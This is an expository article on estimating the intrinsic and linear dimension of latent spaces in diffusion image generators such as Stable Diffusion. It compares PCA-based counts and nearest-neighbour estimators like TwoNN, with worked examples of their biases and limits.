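# Measuring the dimension and semantic structure of latent spaces in image generation models

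## What a latent space is and what its dimension means

An image generator turns random numbers, and usually a text prompt, into a picture by computing a series of internal arrays of numbers. The set of values that one of these arrays can take is a latent space, called "latent" because users see only the resulting picture, not the values. Each possible setting of the array is one point in the space. An array of 16,384 numbers gives a space with 16,384 axes. The model's specification lists this count, which is called the ambient dimension.

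The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move and still represent an image of the kind the model makes. It is harder to measure than the ambient dimension, and estimates of it are far lower. In *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, Kvinge, Brown and Godfrey (2023) generated 5,000 images for each of four prompts with Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. Their estimates ranged from about 55 to 85 for an array of 16,384 numbers.

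Even if that is roughly right, it takes several further steps, any of which can fail, to conclude that a few dozen well-chosen controls would cover everything the model does with a given prompt and that a person could label them.

### From noise to pixels

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Its developers train it in two stages. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller array and a decoder turns the array back into an image. Then they freeze the autoencoder and train a separate network, the denoiser, only on the small arrays. They split the training this way to reduce computation. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and a diffusion model that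 works on pixels has to process all of it.

According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the encoder in version 1 of Stable Diffusion shrinks an image's height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers at each position. This compresses a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384. The compressed version is called the VAE latent, after the type of autoencoder used, a variational autoencoder. The 48-fold reduction loses some detail.

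To train the denoiser, the developers add a random amount of Gaussian noise to a VAE latent and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent, the image's caption, and the noise level. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

To generate an image, a text encoder called CLIP first converts the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The sampler (the program that runs the denoiser) fills a 4 × 64 × 64 array with independent Gaussian random numbers. The denoiser estimates the noise in this array, the sampler removes part of it, and the result goes back into the denoiser. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 rounds. The decoder then turns the final array into pixels in a single pass.

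The text enters at every round through cross-attention, in which each position in the denoiser's internal grid computes a weighted mix of the text vectors and adds the result to its own values. Stable Diffusion carries two text arrays. *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) describes the second as the encoding of an empty prompt. The denoiser makes one noise estimate with each array, and the sampler uses the difference between the two estimates to strengthen the prompt's influence on the image.

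### Which array is "the latent space"?

For the generators that came before diffusion models the question had an easy answer. A generative adversarial network (GAN) or a plain variational autoencoder starts from one compact vector, and that vector determines the picture. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, points out that people still carry this picture over to diffusion models, where at least four arrays compete for the name. These are their sizes in Stable Diffusion 1, with the finished image for comparison:

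| Array | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 |
| VAE latent | 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 |
| Bottleneck activations, at each step | 1280 × 8 × 8 | 81,920 |
| Text embedding | 77 × 768 | 59,136 |
| Finished image | 3 × 512 × 512 | 786,432 |

The starting noise and the VAE latent have the same shape but differ greatly in structure. Gaussian noise varies in every direction of its space, so it has no small intrinsic dimension. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) makes this the main contrast with GANs, whose latent vector serves directly as a set of coordinates for the images. Any draw of noise produces an image. Schaerf found that moving the noise a short distance gives a similar image, while moving it further changes the image abruptly to a different one, and that the noise mainly affects composition.

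Only certain values of the VAE latent decode to a picture that resembles a photograph or a painting, and those values look like small, coarse versions of the final image. Schaerf considers this array a poor latent space and compares it to a JPEG file. She also calls its relevance to the final image arbitrary, which is strange because the decoder receives no other input. Each round of denoising between the initial noise and the finished VAE latent produces a partly denoised array. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) treat these arrays as a separate latent space in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*.

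The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1 is a U-Net, a network whose first half repeatedly shrinks the grid of positions while adding numbers at each position, and whose second half reverses this. The bottleneck is where the grid is smallest, at 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, though this array still holds five times as many numbers as the VAE latent. Researchers often call this space h-space. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) defines it as the output of the U-Net's middle layer, while Kvinge and colleagues recorded a layer just before the middle and noted that the name could equally apply to other layers. (Their recorded array had shape 2 × 1280 × 8 × 8, presumably one copy for the prompt and one for the empty prompt.) Two papers that report "the dimension of the bottleneck" may therefore have measured different arrays.

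Researchers study the bottleneck because its values seem to reflect what a picture shows more than how each patch looks. The bottleneck doesn't capture the whole image, because a U-Net's skip connections copy values directly from the first half to the second, so much of the information bypasses the middle. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) joins the bottleneck values from all the steps into one code and notes that even this code does not fully specify the image. For a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1, the code would hold about four million numbers.

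Unlike the other spaces, the text embedding belongs to a separate network. It strongly influences the image, but its geometry does not match the geometry of images. When Schaerf blended the embedding of a dog with that of a rider on a horse, the midpoint produced the interior of a room.

Schaerf also generated two images side by side and inserted the activations of one into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers carried the layout, others the content, and others colour and surface, and the depths of these layers varied between models. She found no single layer that determined the whole output. Measuring the latent space of a diffusion model therefore requires choosing which layers to measure.

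Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use a transformer as the denoiser. A transformer holds the image as a set of vectors called tokens and passes them through a stack of similar layers, so it has no narrowest grid in the middle, as a U-Net does. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes the self-attention tokens of the middle and deep layers as the counterpart of h-space, arguing that attention averages noise away much as the U-Net's shrinking layers do. This is a reason to study those tokens, but results about the U-Net bottleneck still need to be tested on transformers before anyone applies them there.

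Some generators denoise the features of pretrained vision encoders instead of a VAE latent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) study such generators in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, using encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were originally built to recognise and describe images. These features have 768 or 1,024 numbers per image patch, compared with 4 per position in Stable Diffusion 1's latent.

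### The noise level and the score

Take the set of clean arrays, whichever array one has chosen, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. This σ is the noise level. (Many models also shrink the clean array as they add noise, in which case the ratio of the two matters.) The noisy arrays have a probability density p_σ, high where noisy versions of real data pile up and low elsewhere. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of that density:

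$$s(x,\sigma)=\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The first equality defines the score. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a time t in place of σ. The second equality is a standard identity. Here x₀ is the clean array, and the expectation is the average over all clean arrays that could have produced the noisy array x, weighted by how likely each one is. So the score is an arrow from the noisy array to the best guess of the clean one, divided by σ². A network that predicts the noise has learned this arrow up to a known factor.

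The noise level σ sets the scale at which the arrow reflects the structure of the data. At large σ, noisy copies of quite different images overlap, so the best guess is a blurred average of many of them. At small σ, only clean arrays close to x contribute much to the best guess, so the arrow depends on how the data lie near x. A trained diffusion model has learned the arrow at every noise level, so its denoiser can be used to measure dimension.

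### Manifolds, and three ways to count

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close enough, as a curve looks like a line and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. The manifold hypothesis states that data such as images lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it. Many researchers think this partly explains why deep learning succeeds, since learning in a space with hundreds of thousands of independent directions should require an impossible amount of data. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the hypothesis is still debated.

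A circle illustrates the hypothesis. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors in a space with 100 axes, the points a cos θ + b sin θ form a circle. Each point has 100 coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 100. The whole circle lies in the plane spanned by a and b, so its linear dimension, the number of straight axes needed to contain it, is 2. The angle θ alone is enough to locate a point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

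The linear and intrinsic dimensions can differ by much more. Bending the circle out of its plane, first along a third axis, then a fourth, and so on, can raise the linear dimension to 100 while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. A method that counts straight axes will give a large number for such data, and that number will be a correct measure of the linear dimension.

At any point of the original circle there is one tangent direction, along the curve, and 99 normal directions at right angles to it. One of the normals points to the centre and the other 98 leave the plane. A small step along the tangent lands almost on the circle, but the error grows as the square of the step, so a long step ends far from the data. A step along a normal leaves the circle immediately. The average of all the points on the circle is its centre, which is not on the circle. For the same geometric reason, a blend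 of two good latents can decode to a bad picture.

At a point slightly off the circle, the score points back to the circle at a right angle, because the clean points that could have produced that point lie on the nearest stretch of the curve. Kamkari and colleagues state the general result that the score comes to lie along the normal directions as the noise goes to zero. Feng and colleagues work out the simpler case of data on a flat subspace, where the added noise splits into a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part gives the network no information about the clean data.

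Real latents are closer to a circle drawn with a thick pen in a 100-dimensional space. The line is a solid, 100-dimensional tube at scales smaller than its width and a one-dimensional curve at larger scales. Both descriptions are correct, so a dimension is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

So far we have assumed that the data lie on a single manifold with one dimension throughout. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that this assumption is wrong for images. A handwritten 1 varies in fewer ways than a handwritten 8, and one can deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, whereas a path from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. They propose instead the union-of-manifolds hypothesis, that the data lie on several separate manifolds, possibly of different dimension. The local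 intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is then the dimension of the manifold it lies on. Kamkari and colleagues stress that LID depends on the manifold as well as the point. The same image can have a lower LID among the images a model makes for a single prompt than among all the images it can make.

Brown and colleagues tested indirectly whether images form separate islands. They proved that a network that continuously maps one connected cloud of noise to images cannot produce disconnected islands. If the islands are real, training one small generator per class should work better than training one generator on everything with the same computing budget. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, splitting by class lowered the FID score, a distance between generated and real images, from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. But on photographs of house numbers,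 the random split did no worse than the split by class, and on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, the split by class did badly. Their dimension estimates differed between classes on every dataset except the house numbers. The evidence that dimension varies is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that class labels mark the true islands is mixed.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People are quick to call a latent space interpretable when a measurement shows that it has low intrinsic dimension or a few clear clusters, but "interpretable" can mean four different things.

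It may mean that the structure is simple, with few dimensions, straight axes and well-separated groups. This is the only one of the four meanings that a dimension estimate addresses directly. Even here the estimate can mislead, because a one-dimensional curve may wind through a hundred axes in a complicated way.

"Semantic" may mean that people can name the structure. The circle above is simple, but if a and b are arbitrary vectors, θ has no name. Park and colleagues computed directions in the noisy latents of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models without using labels, and named them only afterwards, by looking at how each direction changed the images. Other viewers might have chosen different names.

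A third claim is that the model uses the structure when it makes an image. Finding a concept in an array does not establish this. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) points out that text features enter the U-Net before the bottleneck, so much of the meaning found at the bottleneck may come from CLIP. The later layers may not depend on that meaning at the bottleneck, especially since skip connections bypass it. Testing whether they do requires changing the value there and checking whether the image changes in the way the supposed meaning predicts. A change in the image is weak evidence by itself, because Park and colleagues also moved latents in random directions, and the images degraded.

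Finally, "interpretable" may mean that people can use the structure to predict or control the model on images that were not used to find it. One successful edit is not enough to show this. Park and colleagues found that a direction found at one image did not carry over directly to another. They had to transport it through the bottleneck space, and the more the local geometry of the two images differed, the further the transported direction was from the original.

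The four do not each depend on the one before. For example, someone who types "curly hair" into the prompt box has a fair amount of control over the generator without needing to know its geometry.

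## Choosing what to measure and counting linear directions

The dimension of the latent space is undefined until we choose an array, the denoising step at which to read it, and the set of points to collect. Kvinge and colleagues write $X_i^{p,t}$ for the set of values that layer $i$ can take at step $t$ when the prompt is $p$ and only the starting noise varies. Each choice of $i$, $p$ and $t$ gives a different set, which may have a different dimension.

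### The step and the set of points

Kvinge and colleagues recorded the latent and the bottleneck at all 50 steps for their four prompts, which gave them 200 clouds of points for each array. The estimated dimension of the latent fell steadily from the first step to the last, while that of the bottleneck fell and then rose. They traced the rise to the time-step embedding, a vector that encodes how far sampling has progressed and feeds into the U-Net's layers. When they froze the U-Net's input at step 40 and advanced only the step number, the estimate still rose. A higher bottleneck dimension late in denoising is therefore not evidence that the images have gained new ways to vary.

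Generating images from one prompt with thousands of seeds measures how much the model's output varies when the wording is fixed. This variation depends on the prompt. In Kvinge and colleagues' experiments, even two generic prompts differed by up to 10 dimensions, so the dimension measured for "a cute blue cat" does not describe the model as a whole.

Pooling latents from many prompts adds variation from the wording. The pooled dimension cannot be lower than a single prompt's, and the number of linear directions can be far higher. The average latents of 100 prompts can span 99 directions on their own, even if each prompt's latents vary in only a few ways around their average. The experimenter also has to decide whether to change the seed with the prompt or hold it fixed.

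Running photographs through the VAE encoder gives a set of latents whose dimension depends on the photographs and the encoder, but not on the denoiser. This set can be used to study what the denoiser had to learn, but not what it produces, because a generator can miss kinds of image that are in its training data and can make images unlike any in that data.

One can also follow a single image through denoising and treat the successive arrays as the points. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, did this for five models with 51 time steps each. They counted how many straight directions (principal components, defined below) hold 99.9% of the variance along a path. They made the count for the arrays themselves, for the differences between successive arrays, and for the denoiser's outputs. Three of the models:

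| Model | Numbers in the array | Arrays | Differences | Denoiser outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 3,072 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, pixels | 196,608 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 | 5 | 34 | 28 |

The 5 describes individual sampling paths, not the number of ways in which Stable Diffusion's images vary. A path is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 whatever the model, and its near-flatness comes mostly from how diffusion works. A sampler that gradually undoes the mixing of clean array and noise stays close to the plane that contains its starting noise and its final latent. A rotation within that plane, with an angle fixed by the noise schedule, accounts for 97.5% of the variation along Stable Diffusion's paths. Wang and Vastola also cite a result by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein that the paths of a simple random process, with no images involved,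 are very low-dimensional. Each seed gives a different plane, so we can't tell from a single path how many dimensions all the planes cover together.

### Why the sampler cannot remove dimensions

Taken literally, an estimated dimension of 55 to 85 for the latents of one prompt conflicts with the way many samplers work, as *The Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, and a fixed rule computes each later array from the one before. In the limit of very small steps, this rule is a differential equation, $dz/dt = v(z,t)$, whose velocity $v$ comes from the denoiser's output. If $v$ varies smoothly enough with $z$, two paths that start at different points never meet, and running the equation backwards from a final latent recovers its starting noise.

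The map from noise to final latent is invertible and smooth in both directions. Such a map can stretch and bend a solid region, but it cannot flatten it into fewer dimensions, because some different points would then end up in the same place. The starting noise fills all 16,384 dimensions, so the final latents for a single prompt do too.

One way out is that the latents are nearly flat. Wang and Vastola solved the equation exactly for the case where the clean data form a Gaussian cloud confined to $r$ dimensions. In a direction in which the clean data have variance $\lambda$, the arrays at noise level $\sigma_t$ have a spread of

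$$\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\lambda\alpha_t^2},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the factor by which the model has shrunk the clean data at that step, and reaches 1 at the end. In the other $D-r$ directions $\lambda$ is zero and the spread is just $\sigma_t$. When the noise level has come down to 0.01, the cloud still has 16,384 dimensions, but in most of them it is a hundredth of a unit thick. As with the circle drawn in thick pen, the count is $r$ or 16,384 depending on the scale. Thin directions also add up: 16,300 of them with a spread of 0.01 have more variance in total than one direction with a spread of 1.

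At a noise level of exactly zero, both the thickness and the invertibility disappear, because the velocity becomes infinitely steep as the noise approaches zero. The argument is an idealisation for actual samplers, which take a few dozen finite steps and sometimes add fresh noise at each one. It still rules out the simplest explanation, that the sampler discards thousands of dimensions at some point along the way.

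The other way out is that many different noises give pictures with the same meaning. This is the explanation Yan and colleagues favour. They write the whole process as one map,

$$\Phi=\pi\circ\Psi,$$

in which $\Psi$ is the sampler and $\pi$ extracts the meaning of its output. To compute $\pi$, they pass the picture through a feature extractor, a network such as CLIP or DINOv2 that converts an image into a list of numbers, and describe the result with $k$ coordinates. $\Psi$ is invertible but $\pi$ is not, since two cats with differently placed whiskers can have the same features.

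The derivative of $\Phi$ at a given noise is a matrix with $k$ rows and 16,384 columns. Each entry is the rate at which one semantic coordinate changes as one noise number changes. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent ways a small change in the noise can alter the meaning. If the rank is $k$, the remaining $16{,}384-k$ directions leave every coordinate unchanged to first order. The noises that share one meaning then form a surface of dimension $16{,}384-k$, which Yan and colleagues call a fibre.

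The mathematics is sound, but a small $k$ is an assumption, and the choice of extractor largely determines how small it is. One common version of CLIP returns 768 numbers per image, so the rank is at most 768 and at least 15,616 directions of noise are silent for any generator, including an untrained one that produces static. If $\pi$ returned the VAE latent unchanged, the rank would be 16,384, with no silent directions, and if it returned only a score for how much the picture resembles a cat, the rank would be 1. A "semantic dimension" therefore depends on both the generator and the extractor, and two published values are comparable only if they use the same extractor.

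### Four ways to count straight directions

Once the points are in hand, the cheapest thing to count is straight axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average point from every point. It then finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along them. For 81,920 bottleneck values that matrix would have 6.7 billion entries. With 5,000 samples one can use the 5,000 × 5,000 matrix of inner products between centred samples instead, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. (People also use principal components as directions for editing images, and a good count does not make them good for that.)

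PCA returns a list of eigenvalues, and there are several ways to turn the list into one number. The strictest is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero. A variance threshold gives the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is 10. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas the rank jumps to 11. The entropy-based effective rank is another soft count. It divides each eigenvalue by the total to get a share $p_i$ and computes

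$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which is also 10 for ten equal eigenvalues.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. They sum to 20 and their squares sum to 130, so the participation ratio is 400/130, or 3.1. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 for each of the other five. The entropy of these shares is 1.44, so the effective rank is $e^{1.44}$, or 4.2. The first two components hold 75% of the variance and each later one adds 5%, so it takes five components to reach 90%. The rank is 7 because all seven eigenvalues are nonzero.

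A paper could report any of these as "the dimension" of the same data. Some programs apply the entropy formula to the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. This gives an effective rank of 6.2.

The four rules differ in how much they count small eigenvalues, and in a latent space there may be thousands of those. Put the same seven directions into a space with 1,000 axes and add independent noise with a variance of 0.01 along every axis:

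| Count | Seven directions | With faint noise on 1,000 axes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Effective rank | 4.2 | 49 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 5 | 700 |
| Rank | 7 | 1,000 |

In any one direction, the noise is a hundred times weaker than the weakest of the seven directions, but it makes up a third of the total variance because it is spread over so many directions. The participation ratio is least affected by the noise, since squaring a small eigenvalue makes it negligible. For the same reason, it underweights real but faint variation. A Gaussian cloud with those seven variances has an intrinsic dimension of 7, but its participation ratio is less than 3.5.

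### One motion, many components

For curved data, the participation ratio and the threshold counts can err in the opposite direction, and by much more. For example, an image 64 pixels wide might contain only one soft round blob, which slides sideways and re-enters on the left when it leaves on the right. Only the blob's position changes, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

PCA can only add fixed patterns in varying amounts, and no single pattern added to a picture moves a blob. To shift the blob, the sum has to darken the place it left and brighten the place it reached, for every position it can take. The best patterns for this job are sine and cosine waves across the image. For a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of $w$ pixels, the two waves that complete $k$ cycles across the width each have an eigenvalue proportional to

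$$\exp\left(-4\pi^2k^2w^2/64^2\right).$$

A wide blob needs only slow waves. A narrow one has sharp edges and needs fast waves as well:

| Width of the blob, $w$ | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 pixels | 12 | 12 |
| 1 pixel | 25 | 24 |
| A single lit pixel, moved in whole steps | 63 | 57 |

The number of ways to move is the same in every row, but the distance the blob travels relative to its own size changes. This is important for the VAE latent, which looks like a small version of the picture, because objects appear in different positions in different pictures. A large linear count for such an array may reflect a few objects in many positions. Only the rank has a firm relation to the intrinsic dimension. It can never be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, because a set that lies in the space spanned by seven straight axes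 cannot have more than seven independent directions of movement.

### Scaling, noise and too few samples

Multiplying only some of the numbers in an array by a constant can change three of the four counts, although multiplying all of them by the same constant changes none. Suppose the seven variances above belong to seven uncorrelated features. Recording one of the features with variance 1 in units ten times smaller raises its variance to 100 and lowers the participation ratio from 3.1 to 1.4. Rescaling every feature to variance 1 instead, as analysts often do, raises the ratio to 7, even though the points still vary in the same seven ways. Anyone who compares two layers therefore has to treat their channels alike, because a few channels with large values can make a layer look almost one-dimensional.

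Centring has a similar effect, because an average left in the data acts as one more direction, often a huge one, and pulls the participation ratio towards 1. The usual choice is to subtract each feature's average over the samples. Chun and colleagues distinguish this from subtracting each sample's average over the features, which generally gives a different dimension.

A participation ratio also depends on how many samples went into it. It equals, roughly, the squared average of the samples' squared lengths divided by the average squared inner product over all pairs of samples. In a space with many independent directions two different samples are nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is small. But the average over all pairs includes each sample paired with itself, and that inner product is as large as it can be. With $P$ samples these self-pairs make up a fraction $1/P$ of the total.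 Chun and colleagues derive the resulting law, for samples of similar length and large counts:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{true}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the number of features recorded, and its term matters when these are a small subset of a much larger population, as when electrodes record some of the neurons in a brain. For an image generator, one can usually read every number in the array and drop that term. Small samples make all data look lower-dimensional, and the effect is strongest when the true dimension is high. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion has a true participation ratio of 16,384, but the law predicts a measured value of about 3,800 from 5,000 samples and about 99 from 100. A true value of 50 would be measured as 49.5 from 5,000 samples and 33 from 100.

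Chun and colleagues propose a correction that leaves out the self-pairs by averaging only over products in which the samples are all different. In their simulations, it recovers the known dimension. A cruder check is to repeat the measurement with half the samples and see whether the estimate changes.

Random error has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, computes the participation ratio from averages, each taken over a limited number of contexts. The error left in each average spreads roughly equally over all axes, as in the 1,000-axis example, and raises the ratio. The scatter behind that error differed by a factor of seven hundred between the models compared, so one could easily mistake a difference in error for a difference in dimension. Averaging bottleneck activations over seeds to get one point per prompt creates the same problem. *Through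 the Looking Glass* corrects for it by computing each average twice, from separate halves of the data, and using only products between the halves, in which independent errors cancel on average. Chun and colleagues use the same idea for repeated recordings.

When there are fewer samples than dimensions, the sample size also limits how many directions can be found, because $n$ centred points span at most $n-1$ directions. Wang and Vastola needed 34 components for the step differences of Stable Diffusion, which is about two thirds of the maximum for their roughly 50 differences.

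The limit matters most for the measurements in *The Determinism of Randomness*. To check that meaning depends on few directions of noise, Yan and colleagues nudged the starting noise back and forth along six random directions, using 211 prompts and a generator called Z-Image, and recorded the change in the features. Across six versions of the feature extractor, the effective rank was between 5.3 and 5.4 and the participation ratio between 4.8 and 5.0. Six directions can give at most 6, as they note, so these values mean that nearly every nudge changed the meaning in its own way. The results suggest a minimum of about five semantic directions and set no upper limit. Yan and colleagues read them as a consistent low-dimensional regime that does not depend on the extractor, but agreement between extractors shows little when all of them are near the maximum.

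Yan and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on another generator, FLUX.1. They rotated the starting noise by a small angle in many random directions. Most directions hardly changed the CLIP features, but a few changed them a great deal. For a linear map and random directions, the variance of the squared change, divided by the square of its mean, is 2 divided by the participation ratio of the map's squared singular values. A map with 50 equally sensitive directions would give squared changes that vary by only about 20% around their mean, so a long tail points to fewer sensitive directions. However, they pooled the results from different prompts and seeds. Some prompts are probably more sensitive than others in every direction, and that alone would produce a long tail.

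Applying PCA to a small neighbourhood, where the set is nearly flat, would reduce the effect of curvature, but there are usually too few samples to do this. If a patch has 60 dimensions and the neighbourhood holds 100 points, Chun and colleagues' law predicts a participation ratio of about 38. The neighbourhood would also not be small. If 5,000 points filled a 60-dimensional ball evenly, the 100 nearest to the centre would reach 94% of the way to the edge.

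## Estimating dimension from distances between samples

A small neighbourhood contains far too few samples for PCA to find 60 dimensions. Other methods use only the distances between samples.

If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid block it goes up eightfold. In an evenly filled patch of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ grows like the volume of a ball:

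$$N(r)\approx\rho\,V_d\,r^d.$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of samples per unit of volume and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, but it cancels when one compares two radii:

$$\frac{N(r_2)}{N(r_1)}\approx\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^d.$$

The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula. Gentle bending of the surface has little effect on the estimate, because the straight-line distance between two close points is nearly the same as the distance along the surface.

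One can use this law directly by counting the pairs of samples closer than $r$ and plotting the logarithm of the count against $\ln r$. The slope of the plot is called the correlation dimension, but it is hard to decide which stretch of the plot to measure it on. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, Levina and Bickel (2004) applied this method to 481 video frames of a rotating hand and got 3.9 from one stretch and 19.7 from another.

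### From distances to a number

Levina and Bickel's own estimator needs no plot. Take one sample and the distances $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the density is constant out to $r_k$, each of the $k-1$ inner neighbours is equally likely to lie anywhere in that ball. For an inner neighbour picked at random, $(r_j/r_k)^d$ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Minus the logarithm of such a number averages 1, so $\ln(r_k/r_j)$ averages $1/d$. Averaging the log ratios and inverting gives the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) at that sample:

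$$\hat d_k=\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 8.0, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4. The three log ratios are 0.049, 0.024 and 0.012, which average 0.028, so the estimate is about 35. Dividing their sum by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$, which removes a small bias, gives 24. One sample with four neighbours is clearly too little data for a reliable estimate. According to Levina and Bickel, the variance of a single estimate is about $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 70, the standard deviation is 17, so one has to combine the estimates from many samples.

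How one combines the estimates from different samples also matters. Levina and Bickel take the ordinary mean over all samples and over every $k$ from 10 to 20. With the $k-1$ formula, the mean over samples is a third too high at $k=5$ even on perfect data, and 6% too high at $k=20$. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani, who average the log ratios over all samples and then invert that average.

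TwoNN takes the same idea down to two neighbours. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from two volumes around each sample: the ball that reaches to the nearest neighbour, and the shell between the nearest and the second nearest. At constant density, both volumes follow the same exponential distribution, and the density cancels from their ratio. With $\mu=r_2/r_1$, that ratio is $\mu^d-1$, and it follows that

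$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

So $\ln\mu$ averages $1/d$, and the maximum likelihood estimate from $N$ samples is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(r_2/r_1)_i}.$$

The estimator takes the logarithm of the ratio of the distances from each sample to its second and first nearest neighbours, then divides $N$ by the sum of these logarithms. The method is attractive because it only needs the density to be constant out to the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues instead discard the largest 10% of the ratios, fit a straight line to the sorted remainder, and take its slope as $d$. On a heavy-tailed cloud of 20 dimensions, the fit gave 6 with all the ratios and 22 after the trimming.

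At $d=70$, the mean of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is $1/70$, or 0.0143, so the second neighbour is typically only about 1.4% farther away than the first. The figure is 1.8% at $d=55$ and 1.2% at $d=85$. All the estimates that Kvinge and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion's latents lie between these two dimensions, so their whole range corresponds to a difference of 0.6 percentage points in relative distance.

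With 5,000 samples, random sampling error is only about one dimension. Anything that changes all the distances in the same way can cause a much larger error. Faint variation in thousands of extra directions does this, because it adds almost the same amount $c$ to every squared distance. The nearest neighbours mostly stay the same, but the ratios between distances shrink towards 1 and the estimate rises by a factor of about $1+c/r_1^2$. With 5,000 samples from a Gaussian cloud that has 70 directions of spread 1, adding 16,300 directions of spread 0.05 roughly doubles the estimate.

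### Why the answer tends to come out too low

The law $N(r)\propto r^d$ holds only in a neighbourhood small enough for the density to be constant. In high dimensions, neighbourhoods that small contain too few samples to estimate $d$, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about $10^{21}$ times as many for $d=70$.

A Gaussian cloud with 70 equally wide directions shows how large the effect is, because the distribution of its distances can be calculated. With 5,000 samples, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about three quarters as far away as an average sample. A ball centred on the point and reaching that neighbour covers much of the cloud, and the density falls steeply within it, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than $r^{70}$. TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 41. It would give about 36 with 500 samples and about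 45 with 50,000, so a hundredfold increase in samples removes only about a quarter of the error. Doubling the sample would raise the estimate by little more than 1, which might be mistaken for convergence.

Edges have a similar effect. Points near the edge of the data have fewer neighbours than the law predicts, and in high dimensions almost every point is near an edge. For example, 97% of the volume of a 70-dimensional ball lies in the outer 5% of its radius. Levina and Bickel consider edges the smaller problem. They removed edge points and saw no significant improvement.

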